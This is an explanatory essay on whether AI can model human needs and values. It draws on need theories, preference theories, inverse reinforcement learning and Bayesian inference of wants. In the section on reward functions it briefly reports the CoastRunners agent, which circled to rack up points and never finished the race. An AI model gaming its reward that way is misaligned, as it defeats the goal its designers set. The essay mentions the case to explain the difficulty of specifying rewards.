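# Can artificial agents acquire an objective understanding of human needs and values by modelling people and societies?

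## What are needs, wants and values, and what is a model of them?

Social modelling means building a model of people, groups or a whole society from data on what they do and say, in order to predict or explain them. Economists, pollsters and census offices did this long before computers could learn, but artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the practice. A program can now use a person's purchases, messages or survey answers to forecast what that person will choose or say next, and companies use such forecasts to decide what to recommend. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers disagree on whether such a model could ever amount to objective knowledge of what people need and value, meaning knowledge that holds regardless of what the model's builders think.

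Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls terms like "human values" notoriously imprecise. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also says that researchers rarely deal openly with the difference between values and preferences.

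### Wants, preferences, values, needs and well-being

Suppose a smoker wrongly believes that smoking does almost nothing to her health, and would quit if she knew better. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses a case like this to ask what an AI system should do for someone whose wishes rest on a false belief. The smoker wants a cigarette, values her health and needs to quit, all at the same time, so a helper who set out to give her what she wants would work against what she needs.

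A want is a desire, and a person can have one without weighing it against anything else. A preference ranks one option above another, as when a smoker ranks a cigarette after dinner above no cigarette. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is also subjective, because it always belongs to some person or group. A person can therefore prefer smoking to abstaining even if abstaining is better for her in every respect. Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and any amount of reflection may not settle it.

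Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a choice such as clicking on a link may neither benefit the person who clicks nor reflect her values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates revealed preferences from informed preferences, which are what a person would want if she were rational and knew the facts. A smoker's revealed preference is for cigarettes, but her informed preference is to quit. Information does not always change what a person wants. Plenty of smokers have read the health warnings, and Gabriel notes, following the philosopher David Hume, that a person can reason well, know everything relevant and still pursue an end that harms her.

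A value is something that a person considers important and would give as a reason for a choice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) takes a more exact definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who defines values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. The paper gives the example of choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. The person looks for a place that is open and allows some intimacy. Intimacy counts as a value because it relates to what the person cherishes in a friendship, while opening hours matter only as a means to having dinner.

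Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the line is a bit vague, and health is a good test of it. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy and, if pressed, adds that sickness is painful, so health begins to look like a means of avoiding pain. The smoker would still give her health as a reason for much of what she does, which is enough to make it one of her values in the ordinary sense.

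Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values when they face particular options. Two people can thus rank the options the same way for quite different reasons. De Font-Reaulx uses the word "value" more widely, for any desire or preference, so in his usage the smoker does value smoking. Gabriel describes values, roughly, as facts about what is good or bad and about what ought to be promoted, so a whole society could be wrong about them.

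A need, in the morally important sense, is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not she wants it. The word is also used more loosely, and *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) separates goal needs, which depend on what someone is trying to do, from welfare needs, which concern a certain minimum quality of life. A friend or a toothbrush is a welfare need, while the paper's example of a goal need is a match to light a cigarette. A smoker can therefore need a match in one sense and need to stop smoking in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* traces a similar distinction to the philosopher David Wiggins. It makes sense to ask what someone needs a hat for, but when someone needs food, avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means.

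People want many things they do not need, and they may not want what they need because they do not see its importance, as the eating habits of many young children show. Colton observes that people have never even thought of much of what they need. Philosophers disagree about which needs belong on a list and whether any such list could be objective.

Smoking does not harm everyone who smokes, so it may seem too strong to say that the smoker must stop in order to avoid harm. Colton answers this by extending the idea of need to danger, since people need seat belts and vaccinations even though, with luck, they would come to no harm without them. Addiction is a harder problem, because the smoker may also need to smoke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on needs, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt counted among morally serious needs those that arise from a desire a person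 cannot get rid of, because refusing it harms her. On that view, an addicted smoker needs her cigarette tonight. Colton's treatment of a painful but useful dental appointment suggests a reply. The patient does not need to skip the appointment, even though skipping it would spare her some pain tomorrow, because the later benefit outweighs the pain. By the same reasoning, the smoker would need to quit despite the suffering of withdrawal. That suffering is still real, and a model of her long-term health alone would miss it.

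Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. In everyday speech the word usually has to do with health, but in the philosophical sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out, health is only one part of it. Theories of well-being fall into three main families, and they judge the cigarette differently:

- Hedonist theories look at the balance of pleasure over pain, and so set tonight's enjoyment against later suffering.
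- Desire theories look at whether people get what they want. The simplest version counts the cigarette in the smoker's favour, although few philosophers hold that satisfying just any preference improves a life.
- Objective list theories name goods, such as friendship or health, that benefit people whether or not they care about them. Damage to the smoker's lungs counts against her well-being even if she never minds it.

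### Learning systems, rewards and utilities

A learning system is a computer program that works out how to do its task from data or experience, rather than following instructions a programmer wrote in advance. An artificial agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and makes decisions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents learn by trial and error, using a method called reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a number in return, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total over time.

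Those numbers come from the reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome. The system tries to make the total as large as possible. Writing a good reward function is difficult. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles, collected a high score and never finished the race.

A utility function also assigns numbers to outcomes, but its purpose is to describe a ranking. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 300, 20 and 1 as long as only the order matters. In a more demanding version, the sizes of the gaps indicate how strongly she prefers one thing to another. Earlier economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure, but in the modern sense the preferences come first and the numbers only represent them.

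What drops out of such a ranking is the reason behind it. De Font-Reaulx points out that a utility function can show that a woman ranks being vaccinated highly and being free of flu highly, but has no means of showing that she cares about the vaccination because of the flu. He proposes a richer calculation, in which the worth of an outcome to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she cares about:

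worth of an outcome = worth in itself + expected effect on everything else she cares about

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoker values the enjoyment of smoking at 2 and a serious illness at −100. She believes her chance of illness is 5% whether or not she smokes, so smoking has a total value of 2 to her, and she smokes. Now suppose she learns that smoking raises the chance to 30%. Her expected loss from illness if she smokes rises from 5 to 30, so the total value of smoking falls to 2 − 25 = −23, and she prefers not to smoke. Her preference has reversed because her belief changed, while her enjoyment of smoking and her dread of illness stayed the same.

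A language model is a system that learns to write text by training on a very large body of it, typically by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots run on such models. Developers train most of these models further, and Klingefjord and colleagues describe the most widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People, usually paid workers, compare possible answers. A separate model, the reward model, learns to score answers in line with those comparisons, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This process does not separate preferences from values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* says that the method treats all feedback uniformly, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. If one worker dislikes the tone of an answer and another finds it cruel, each may supply one comparison, and the reward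 model does not record their reasons separately.

### Modelling a person, a population and a society

Social modelling takes place at three scales, and each draws on different data.

A model of one person uses what that person has done and said, such as purchases, messages, interviews and questionnaire answers. A very simple model could use only a shop's record of when the smoker buys cigarettes. Such data are limited because people act on only a small part of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx, for example, would not like a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to act on that preference.

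A model of a population uses the same kind of information about many people, such as a national survey, health records or the logs of a streaming service. It can then use patterns across people to infer what is missing for one of them. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Spotify can predict that a listener will enjoy a band she has never heard, because it has data on what she and other listeners have played. The method is weaker when the circumstances are highly personal. High earners are more likely to prefer opera to country music, but knowing this does little to help predict what one high earner will want on the evening of a funeral.

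A model of a society has to represent how people affect one another, and the institutions and customs they live under. Its data can include censuses, tax registers, laws, news reports, and records of who works, lives or trades with whom. A population model of smoking may treat each smoker as a separate row in a table, but a model of the society would also have to account for friends who take up smoking together, or a law that bans smoking indoors. Gabriel argues that even to grasp what somebody intends by a single instruction, an AI system may need to understand the culture, institutions and practices that give the words their implied meaning.

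Researchers at every scale check a model by comparing its predictions with what people actually did or said, commonly using correlation or R-squared. Correlation measures how closely predictions and real results rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). R-squared measures how much smaller the model's squared errors are than those from guessing the average for everybody, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. Suppose four people smoke 2, 4, 6 and 8 cigarettes a day and a model predicts 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is 1, but the squared errors add up to 16, against 20 for guessing the average of 5 each time, so R-squared is only 1 − 16/20 = 0.2. Some researchers use the name R-squared for the square of the correlation, which would be 1 here, so readers may need to check which version a study reports.

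### Prediction, understanding and permission

The question of whether artificial agents can acquire an objective understanding of human needs and values contains several questions, and evidence on one may have little bearing on the others.

Whether a system can predict what people want is a question about accuracy. The smoker's shop could test this by forecasting her purchases for a month and then counting the packets she buys. A correlation or an R-squared can summarise the result.

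Accurate predictions may not show that a system understands what matters to people. The shop's forecast could be right every time and include neither the smoker's concern for her health nor the mistake that keeps her smoking. A harder test would be whether a system could work out what she would do if she learned the truth, and why. People who agree that a system passes this test may still disagree about whether passing amounts to understanding.

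Even if the system correctly concludes that the smoker needs to stop, other people may not be entitled to act on that conclusion. Somebody could tell her to stop, refuse to sell her cigarettes, or raise the price of her insurance. Interfering with her choice for her own good and without her consent would be paternalism, and a more accurate model does not by itself make that permissible. Gabriel argues more generally that nobody can work out what ought to happen simply by studying what people do or believe, since they could be mistaken. He also separates a person's interests from what it is right to do about them, since theft may well be in the thief's interest. It also matters who holds the model, because a doctor whom the smoker has asked for advice is in a different position from an insurer or a government whose advice she has not sought.

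## Are there objective facts about human needs?

Gough (2014) argues in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* that claims about needs are objective and claims about preferences are subjective. In Gough's examples, a diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it, because the need depends on how her body works, whereas her preference for David Bowie over the Beatles depends on what she thinks of the music. But there are facts about her preferences too, since a friend who thinks she prefers the Beatles is wrong. "Objective" has at least three meanings here, and a model's understanding of people could be objective in one sense but not another.

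### Three meanings of "objective"

One meaning of "objective" is accurate about what a person actually values. A model meets this standard if it ranks Bowie and the Beatles in the same order as the diabetic does and, for choices that matter more to her, gives the reasons she would give. She is usually the best judge of whether the model is right about her, but she can be mistaken about herself. For example, she may sincerely say that she values thrift while spending most of what she earns.

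A finding can also be objective in the sense that it does not depend on who observes it. Two laboratories that test the same blood sample should report nearly the same sugar level, whatever the technicians think of diabetics. A model of someone's values would meet this standard if several teams with different opinions, working separately, built models that described her in the same way. The models could still all be wrong, for example if every team assumed that people value whatever they spend most on.

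"Objective" can also describe what is good for a person regardless of what she thinks about it. In this sense, a model would have to be right both that the diabetic will become seriously ill without insulin and that illness is bad for her. Blood tests help with the prediction, but they don't establish that illness is bad, or how bad it is compared with losing her job or her faith. Theories of need mostly try to defend this more demanding kind of objectivity.

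### Needs and serious harm

The philosopher Brian Barry denied that needs matter in themselves. In his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "she needs X" is always short for "she needs X in order to do Y", and only Y matters. If he is right, a need is only as objective as the purpose it serves. David Wiggins replied that needing food, unlike needing a hat, doesn't depend on a further purpose.

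To decide which of these needs matter morally, Wiggins then asks how bad the harm would be if the need went unmet, whether the need is entrenched, meaning that nobody can do much to change it, and whether anything else would do instead. The need for insulin meets all three criteria for a diabetic whose body makes none, because she would become gravely ill without it, cannot change what her body requires and has hardly any alternative. A Ferrari's need for new leather seats does not qualify, because going without them causes no serious harm.

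Needs and wants also differ logically, a point Gough takes from Wiggins. Claims about needs stay true when one name for a thing replaces another, so a diabetic who needs insulin needs it whatever it is called. Claims about wants may not, because someone can want to hear David Bowie and have no wish to hear David Jones if she does not know that this was Bowie's original name. A model of her wants therefore has to represent how she thinks of things, while a model of her needs has to represent how those things affect her.

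Colton considers Wiggins's account inadequate and proposes that people need whatever the expected quality of their lives depends on. To find out whether a patient needs a drug, a doctor would compare how the patient's life would go with and without it, and a clinical trial can provide part of the answer. The doctor would still have to decide what counts as a better life. Wiggins's analysis does not settle that either, because it explains what a need is but does not list what people need.

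### Deriving a list

Doyal and Gough, in *A Theory of Human Need*, a book of 1991, try to derive a list from premises that anyone could accept. They claim that all people have objective needs for health and autonomy. Gough (2003), in *Lists and thresholds*, sets out the argument, which borrows from Immanuel Kant:

1. People have very different goals, but serious harm badly hampers anyone in pursuing her own idea of a good life. Since people pursue their goals among other people, this harm also amounts to an inability to take a proper part in society.
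2. Acting on any goal at all takes a living body, and a mind that can form aims, work out how to achieve them and choose. Physical health and autonomy are therefore basic needs in every culture.
3. Some things improve health or autonomy everywhere. The natural and social sciences can discover what they are, and Doyal and Gough call them intermediate needs.

The argument does not depend on any one way of life being best. A monk and a banker may disagree about how to live, but both need enough health and autonomy to live as they think right. Autonomy here means the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on mental health, an understanding of one's culture, and opportunities to do things that matter in one's society. Doyal and Gough add a higher level, critical autonomy, which includes the ability to question the rules of one's culture and to work with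 others to change them.

Of the eleven intermediate needs, six mainly support physical health: nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, a safe workplace, a safe physical environment, safe birth control and childbearing, and appropriate health care. The other five mainly support autonomy: a secure childhood, close relationships, physical security, economic security and education. Sexual relationships do not qualify, because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them.

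Another philosopher, David Braybrooke, does include sexual activity in his list of needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks what people need in order to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers. Braybrooke could agree with Doyal and Gough on every fact about sex and health and still produce a different list, because he starts from a different account of what people need things for.

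Gough also argues that a surplus of one thing on the list cannot make up for a shortage of another. Extra schooling does not help someone who is starving. Each intermediate need also has a threshold, so more food improves health only up to a point. A reward function that simply added up food and schooling would be wrong, because a high enough score for schooling could cancel out starvation.

### Constant needs and changing satisfiers

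In *Development and Human Needs*, Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn distinguish needs from "satisfiers", the means of meeting them. Food, for example, is a satisfier of the need for subsistence, not a need itself. They name nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. They believe these needs are the same in all cultures and periods, and that only the satisfiers vary. To help communities think about their own satisfiers, they cross the nine needs with four categories (being, having, doing and interacting) to make a grid of 36 cells. The row for understanding includes curiosity, teachers, studying and schools.

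Breastfeeding meets a baby's needs for subsistence, protection, affection and identity at once. Other supposed satisfiers do damage, such as censorship, which governments may justify as protection but which harms people's understanding, participation and creativity. According to this theory, needs change only as slowly as the species evolves, while satisfiers change with history and goods with fashion. Boltvinik (2024) critically assesses the theory in *Contribuciones de Max Neef et al. a la teoría de las necesidades* and treats these different rates of change as one of its key contributions.

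The evidence that the nine needs are constant is thin. Max-Neef and colleagues admit they cannot be certain and appeal largely to common sense. They suspect the needs for identity and freedom appeared later than the others, and they leave out transcendence because they do not yet consider it universal. The distinction between needs and satisfiers also makes the theory hard to refute. If some society seemed to have no need for idleness, a defender could answer that its members meet the need in a way outsiders have not recognised.

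Doyal and Gough use the same distinction but give researchers more to check. They look for properties that satisfiers must have everywhere. Cuisines differ, but any diet has to supply enough calories, and any house has to keep out the weather and disease-carrying animals. Observers who disagree about politics or religion can still measure whether a diet or house meets these requirements.

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed self-determination theory, which proposes a shorter list of three universal psychological needs. In Gough's summary, autonomy means regulating one's own actions and endorsing them, competence means feeling able to achieve results, and relatedness means feeling cared for by others and significant to them. According to the theory, nobody can experience well-being unless these needs are met.

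Gough regards this as powerful support, since the psychologists worked independently of him and Doyal. But the two theories agree less closely than they appear to, because they define "autonomy" differently. Suppose a clerk hates her job but has decided, knowing all the facts, to keep it for the salary. She has autonomy as Doyal and Gough define it, because she can make informed choices, but she may lack it as Ryan and Deci define it, because she does not endorse her work.

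### A survey of 123 countries

Abraham Maslow's hierarchy is probably the best-known psychological theory of human needs. It places food and safety below friendship and respect, and holds that people generally turn to the higher needs once they have secured the lower ones. Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested it in 2011. According to the University of Illinois, they used Gallup World Poll data from 123 countries in every major region of the world. Between 2005 and 2010, the poll's questions covered money, food, shelter, safety, social support and feeling respected, among other things. The university reported that people could have positive feelings and enjoy life even when they lacked basic necessities.

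That finding counts against a strict hierarchy, but it doesn't contradict Doyal and Gough's theory. They define serious harm as an inability to pursue one's goals and take part in society, rather than as unhappiness, so a hungry person who enjoys her life still needs food. Surveys like this one could more easily count against self-determination theory, which predicts that people who lack relatedness, for example, will feel worse.

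Comparisons of happiness between countries have their own problems. Gough notes that people adjust their expectations to their circumstances, and that people in cultures that prize modesty, as in some East Asian countries, report lower well-being. In a poll, the same person also answers the questions about both her needs and her feelings, so some of the correlation between the answers could come from cheerful people answering everything favourably.

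Gough rejects Maslow's theory for a different reason. Maslow wrote about what drives people to act, but people can need something without feeling any urge to get it. A model that learned only from people's choices would miss such needs.

### The case for preferences

Standard welfare economics does not use the concept of need. It assumes that individuals are the best judges of their own interests and counts them as better off when they get more of what they prefer, so no expert has to decide what is good for anyone else.

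Gough objects that people may want things out of ignorance, and that poor people often lower their desires to fit what they can get. Markets also shape the wants they satisfy, so satisfied customers are weak evidence that a market serves people well. He also cites the philosopher Henry Shue's complaint that economists treat a gourmet's wish for more seasoning and a starving child's wish for water as preferences that differ only in how much someone would pay.

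Informed-preference theories can account for ignorance. They hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the preferences she would have if she were informed. A diabetic who has never heard of insulin would presumably want it if she knew what it did. These theories therefore allow a person to be wrong about her own good, but it still depends on her attitudes.

In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Griffin imagines a group of scholars who can have either a library extension or exercise equipment. The equipment would serve their health, which is a need, while the library extension would satisfy only an informed desire. Griffin finds it odd to think anyone has a duty to provide the equipment when the scholars care more about the library. A need theorist could reply that scholars who can walk to the library are probably healthy enough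 to avoid serious harm. That reply would fail if their doctors expected them to have heart attacks, and theories based on needs and on informed desires might then support different choices.

Better information does less to correct desires that people have lowered to fit their circumstances. Someone who has always been poor may know exactly what richer people have and may have taught herself not to want it. An informed-preference theorist could count only preferences that people form under fair conditions, but would then need an account of fair conditions that does not rest on the preferences themselves.

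Objective-list theories define what is good for people without reference to desire. Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities comes close to this, although she offers it as a basis for constitutions and not as a complete account of a good life. Gough reports that her list includes bodily health and practical reason, but also play and living with concern for animals and nature. It goes well beyond the minimum that people need to avoid serious harm.

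A common worry about such lists is that they count things as good for people who do not care about them. A woman with no interest in animals might reasonably ask how their company would improve her life. Nussbaum partly answers this by saying that the woman should have the opportunity to live with concern for animals but does not have to take it. Gough finds it incredible that this opportunity should rank alongside bodily integrity, and Nussbaum acknowledges that people have not reached a consensus on it.

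### Whose culture do the lists reflect?

Relativists argue that such lists mostly reflect the culture of the people who write them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of members of a Bedouin tribe who say they need camels, swords and good copies of the Koran, and young New Yorkers who say they need fast internet access and reliable public transport. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book of the same title, argues that a very abstract list avoids this objection but has little political use, and that each added practical detail makes the list more useful but also more likely to be a generalisation from its authors' own time and place.

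Some evidence supports the charge. Gough cites a survey in which David Clark asked poor people in a South African township and a village what a good life required. Clark concluded that Nussbaum's list neglected much of what they mentioned, including working conditions, secure incomes, sleep and rest. He attributed this to the influence of Aristotle, who was mainly concerned with male Greek citizens, not with labourers, women or slaves. Gough says that his and Doyal's list covers all of these things, although neither sleep nor rest is among its eleven headings.

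Need theorists reply that tuberculosis disables people in every culture, however they explain it, and that people generally try to get rid of it. Gough makes a similar case for severe depression, which he associates with hopelessness and a lack of energy in every culture, though he concedes that his and Doyal's treatment of mental illness is not systematic. Nussbaum argues that anyone who defends local customs out of respect for people's choices has already accepted one universal value, the opportunity to choose.

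David Miller concedes more to the relativist in his reply. He holds that people need whatever a minimally decent life requires in their own society, so a person needs to be able to read in a technologically advanced society but perhaps not elsewhere. On this view, needs vary between societies but are not a matter of opinion. For example, an illiterate person in a modern city needs to learn to read whether or not she agrees.

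The lists also overlap. Gough reports that Sabina Alkire found 39 lists of the dimensions of human development, examined nine closely and saw wide agreement among those nine. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the lists' authors had similar educations. Agreement is greatest on bodily needs. *Winter is coming*, a 2023 study of how laypeople think about needs, observes that almost all authors accept physical integrity as a basic need, but that there are countless theories of what else belongs on the list.

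Gough answers the relativist by proposing that experts write the list of needs with ordinary people, combining scientific knowledge with what those people know from their own lives, partly because plans that officials impose from above can be oppressive or absurd. A nutritionist may know how many calories a child requires, while the child's neighbours know which foods families will eat. Gough would let local people change the experts' view of how to secure health, but not remove health from the list of basic needs. A relativist might well complain that this leaves the most important decision with the experts.

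### From "people value this" to "this is valuable"

Even if a model could predict without error what everyone alive values, and it showed that nearly everyone in a certain town values family honour, it would not follow that family honour is valuable, since people can be mistaken, as Gabriel pointed out. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that whatever people value after careful reflection is good, and no amount of observation can establish that premise. If researchers asked the townspeople whether they accept it, the answers would only show what they believe.

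More data can still correct other mistakes. Researchers might find that they had interviewed too few women, or that people cared less about honour once they learned how many deaths it had caused. Someone who holds an informed-preference theory would consider the second finding highly relevant to what is good for the town, while someone who holds an objective-list theory might accept the finding but deny that it changes what is good for the town. They disagree about which theory is correct, and a larger survey would not resolve that.

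A person can need something without anyone having a reason to provide it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man with a migraine needs a painkiller, which looks like both a fact about him and a reason to give him one. But an arsonist needs a match, and nobody has a reason to hand him one. Needs seem to provide such reasons only when meeting them protects people from harm, and calling something a harm already involves judging that it is bad.

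Doyal and Gough openly begin with ethical reasoning and then use scientific evidence to find out what health and autonomy require. Their argument that societies must meet people's needs, which Gough sets out, also has a moral starting point. Societies impose duties on their members, and it makes no sense to impose a duty on someone who cannot carry it out, so a society must ensure that its members have what they need to do their duty. A critic could accept every medical fact in the book and still reject this argument, for example because babies have no duties, but few people would conclude that society owes them nothing.

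The same difficulty arises for a single person on hunger strike. She needs food to stay alive, which is a physiological fact, and a good model of her values might show that she cares more about her cause than about her life. Her doctors could know both facts for certain and still disagree about whether she is making a mistake.

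## How can a machine infer what a person wants?

A machine often has only a record of what someone did, and has to infer from it what they wanted. People reason this way all the time. If they see a man running towards a bus stop, they assume he wants to catch the bus. Computer scientists have turned this reasoning into calculations, but the same behaviour usually fits many different wants.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

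Inverse reinforcement learning runs ordinary reinforcement learning backwards: it starts from behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers list the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her in each one, and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation.
2. The system records what she does. Researchers call a complete rule for what she would do in every situation her "policy".
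3. The researchers assume something about how she turns her wants into actions, such as that she always picks the best option.
4. The system searches for a reward function under which someone who acts in that way would do what she did.
5. The system uses this reward function to choose its own actions, including in situations where it has never observed her.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that researchers often prefer learning a person's rewards to copying their behaviour when a system has to outperform people or work somewhere new. If roadworks close a driver's usual route, a car that has learned she dislikes motorways can look for another route that avoids them, unlike a car that has only copied her habits.

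The third step causes most of the trouble. Early methods looked for rewards under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Most researchers now assume "noisy rationality" instead, which means that people usually choose what they want more but sometimes slip. For two options, A and B, the rule is:

probability of choosing A = e^(U(A)/τ) ÷ [e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ)]

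Here U(A) is how much the person wants A, e is about 2.718, and τ, the "temperature", sets how erratic the person's choices are. Suppose a shopper called Ben buys tuna 73 times out of 100 and anchovies the other 27. At a temperature of 1, this implies that he values tuna about 1 point more than anchovies. At a temperature of 3, the same purchases imply a gap of about 3 points. That ambiguity does little harm, because he prefers tuna in both cases.

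Systematic mistakes are a more serious problem than random ones. A system that assumes people's mistakes are random would become more confident every day that a smoker wants to smoke, even if she decides every morning to quit tomorrow. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how Owain Evans and colleagues infer particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, at the same time as preferences. This helps if the researchers have included the right bias among the possibilities.

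### Beliefs and wants together

People also act against their own wants because they have the facts wrong. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. Bayesian theory of mind infers beliefs and wants together, by asking which combination makes the action most probable and how probable each combination was to begin with. It uses Bayes' rule:

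P(want | action) = P(action | want) × P(want) ÷ P(action)

P(want) is the prior, the probability that Ben has this want before anyone sees him act. It could come from his earlier purchases or from what other shoppers buy. P(action | want) is the probability that he would take this can if he had the want, and P(action) is the probability that he would take it, averaged over every want he might have.

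De Font-Reaulx gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the prior probability that Ben wants anchovies is 0.10 and the probability that he wants tuna is 0.90. He takes the anchovy can with probability 0.95 if he wants anchovies, and with probability 0.05 if he wants tuna, because he might misread the label. Then:

P(wants anchovies | takes the can) = (0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.095 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 0.68

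The remaining 0.32 is the probability that he wanted tuna and took the wrong can. If the system already had data showing that Ben hates anchovies, it might start from a prior of 0.01 that he wanted them. The probability that he wanted anchovies would then be about 0.16, and a mistake would be the more likely explanation, even though Ben's behaviour is the same in both cases.

Further evidence can correct a poor prior. Suppose Ben comes back to exchange the can, which he would do with probability 0.60 if he had wanted tuna and 0.02 if he had wanted anchovies. The probability that he wanted anchovies then falls from 0.68 to about 0.07. The exchange is informative only because the two explanations predict it with different probabilities. If two explanations gave the same predictions about everything Ben would ever do, watching him for longer could not show which was right.

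### Why behaviour fits many explanations

Many different sets of wants and beliefs fit the same behaviour, a problem that philosophers and computer scientists call underdetermination. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and errors. They show that even if a machine knew what she would do in every situation, for any reward function there would be some planner that produced exactly that behaviour.

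If Ben always eats tuna for lunch, for example, all of these descriptions fit:

- Ben likes tuna and is good at getting what he likes.
- Ben hates tuna and reliably chooses whatever he hates most.
- Ben wants nothing in particular and eats tuna out of fixed habit.
- Ben finds it rewarding to do whatever he in fact does.

These descriptions predict the same lunches, but they would lead a helper to act very differently. If it accepted the second, it would hide the tuna. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how badly such a helper could do. If the helper assumes nothing about Ben's rationality, then whatever it does, Ben could have wants that make its mistake at least half as bad as the worst one possible.

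Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this principle does not rule out the idea that Ben hates tuna and always picks it, even though that idea sounds contrived. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the rewards and one for the planner, so the program hardly gets longer. The explanation that Ben picks tuna out of habit, whatever he wants, is also very short. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, and this one adds almost nothing to a plain description of it.

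A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to describe Ben's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants would have to include the size of such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic explanation more complex than the silly ones, but this is a conjecture they do not prove. Their point about opposites does not rely on the conjecture, but it does assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the right answer had the shortest program.

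Even so, people work out each other's wants every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. Fairly modest assumptions of this kind, which they call normative assumptions, rule out the strangest explanations. A machine that assumes Ben gets what he wants more often than he would by acting at random can reject the idea that he hates tuna. If it also assumes that people care about results, such as a good lunch, it can reject the idea that he simply wants to do whatever he does. It still could not tell whether he wanted his third glass of wine or drank it in a lapse.

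Researchers have tried several ways to handle such cases. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a conference submission, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this a promising first try. Another approach assumes that people make the best use of limited time and brainpower, but Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard to do in practice. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

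The machine could also ask Ben about the wine, or leave the decision to him. His answer would be useful evidence, but even the order of the questions can change people's judgements of their own values, and relying on his answer assumes that he knows himself well.

The theorem only covers behaviour, and neuroscientists can study planners in other ways, such as by measuring brain activity while people choose. This could well rule out some planners, but someone would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting and which count as error.

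None of this makes inference hopeless, but separate teams whose models of Ben agree may simply share the same normative assumptions.

### Values that never show in behaviour

Even a machine that interpreted every action correctly would learn only what Ben wants in the few matters he gets the chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx calls the difficulty of predicting his other preferences the value generalization problem. It gets harder as systems become more powerful. Software that picks the next song only has to predict taste in music, but a system that could reshape an economy would have to predict how people would feel about events that have never happened to anyone.

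De Font-Reaulx's answer is to infer values, in his wide sense of the word, from other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, since it would threaten the cousin's health and the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. Written out in full, his formula for the value of an outcome o is:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

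Here r(o) is the worth of o in itself, and x₁ to xₙ are the other outcomes that o affects. The impact on any one of them is:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

The sign ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. The formula is what she expects if o happens minus what she expects if it does not.

To put invented numbers on de Font-Reaulx's vaccination example, suppose Miriam values having flu at −50 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. The vaccine's impact is then (−50 × 0.08) − (−50 × 0.20) = 6. If a sore arm makes the vaccination itself worth −1, its total value is 5, so she gets vaccinated. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and the total −1, so she would stay at home.

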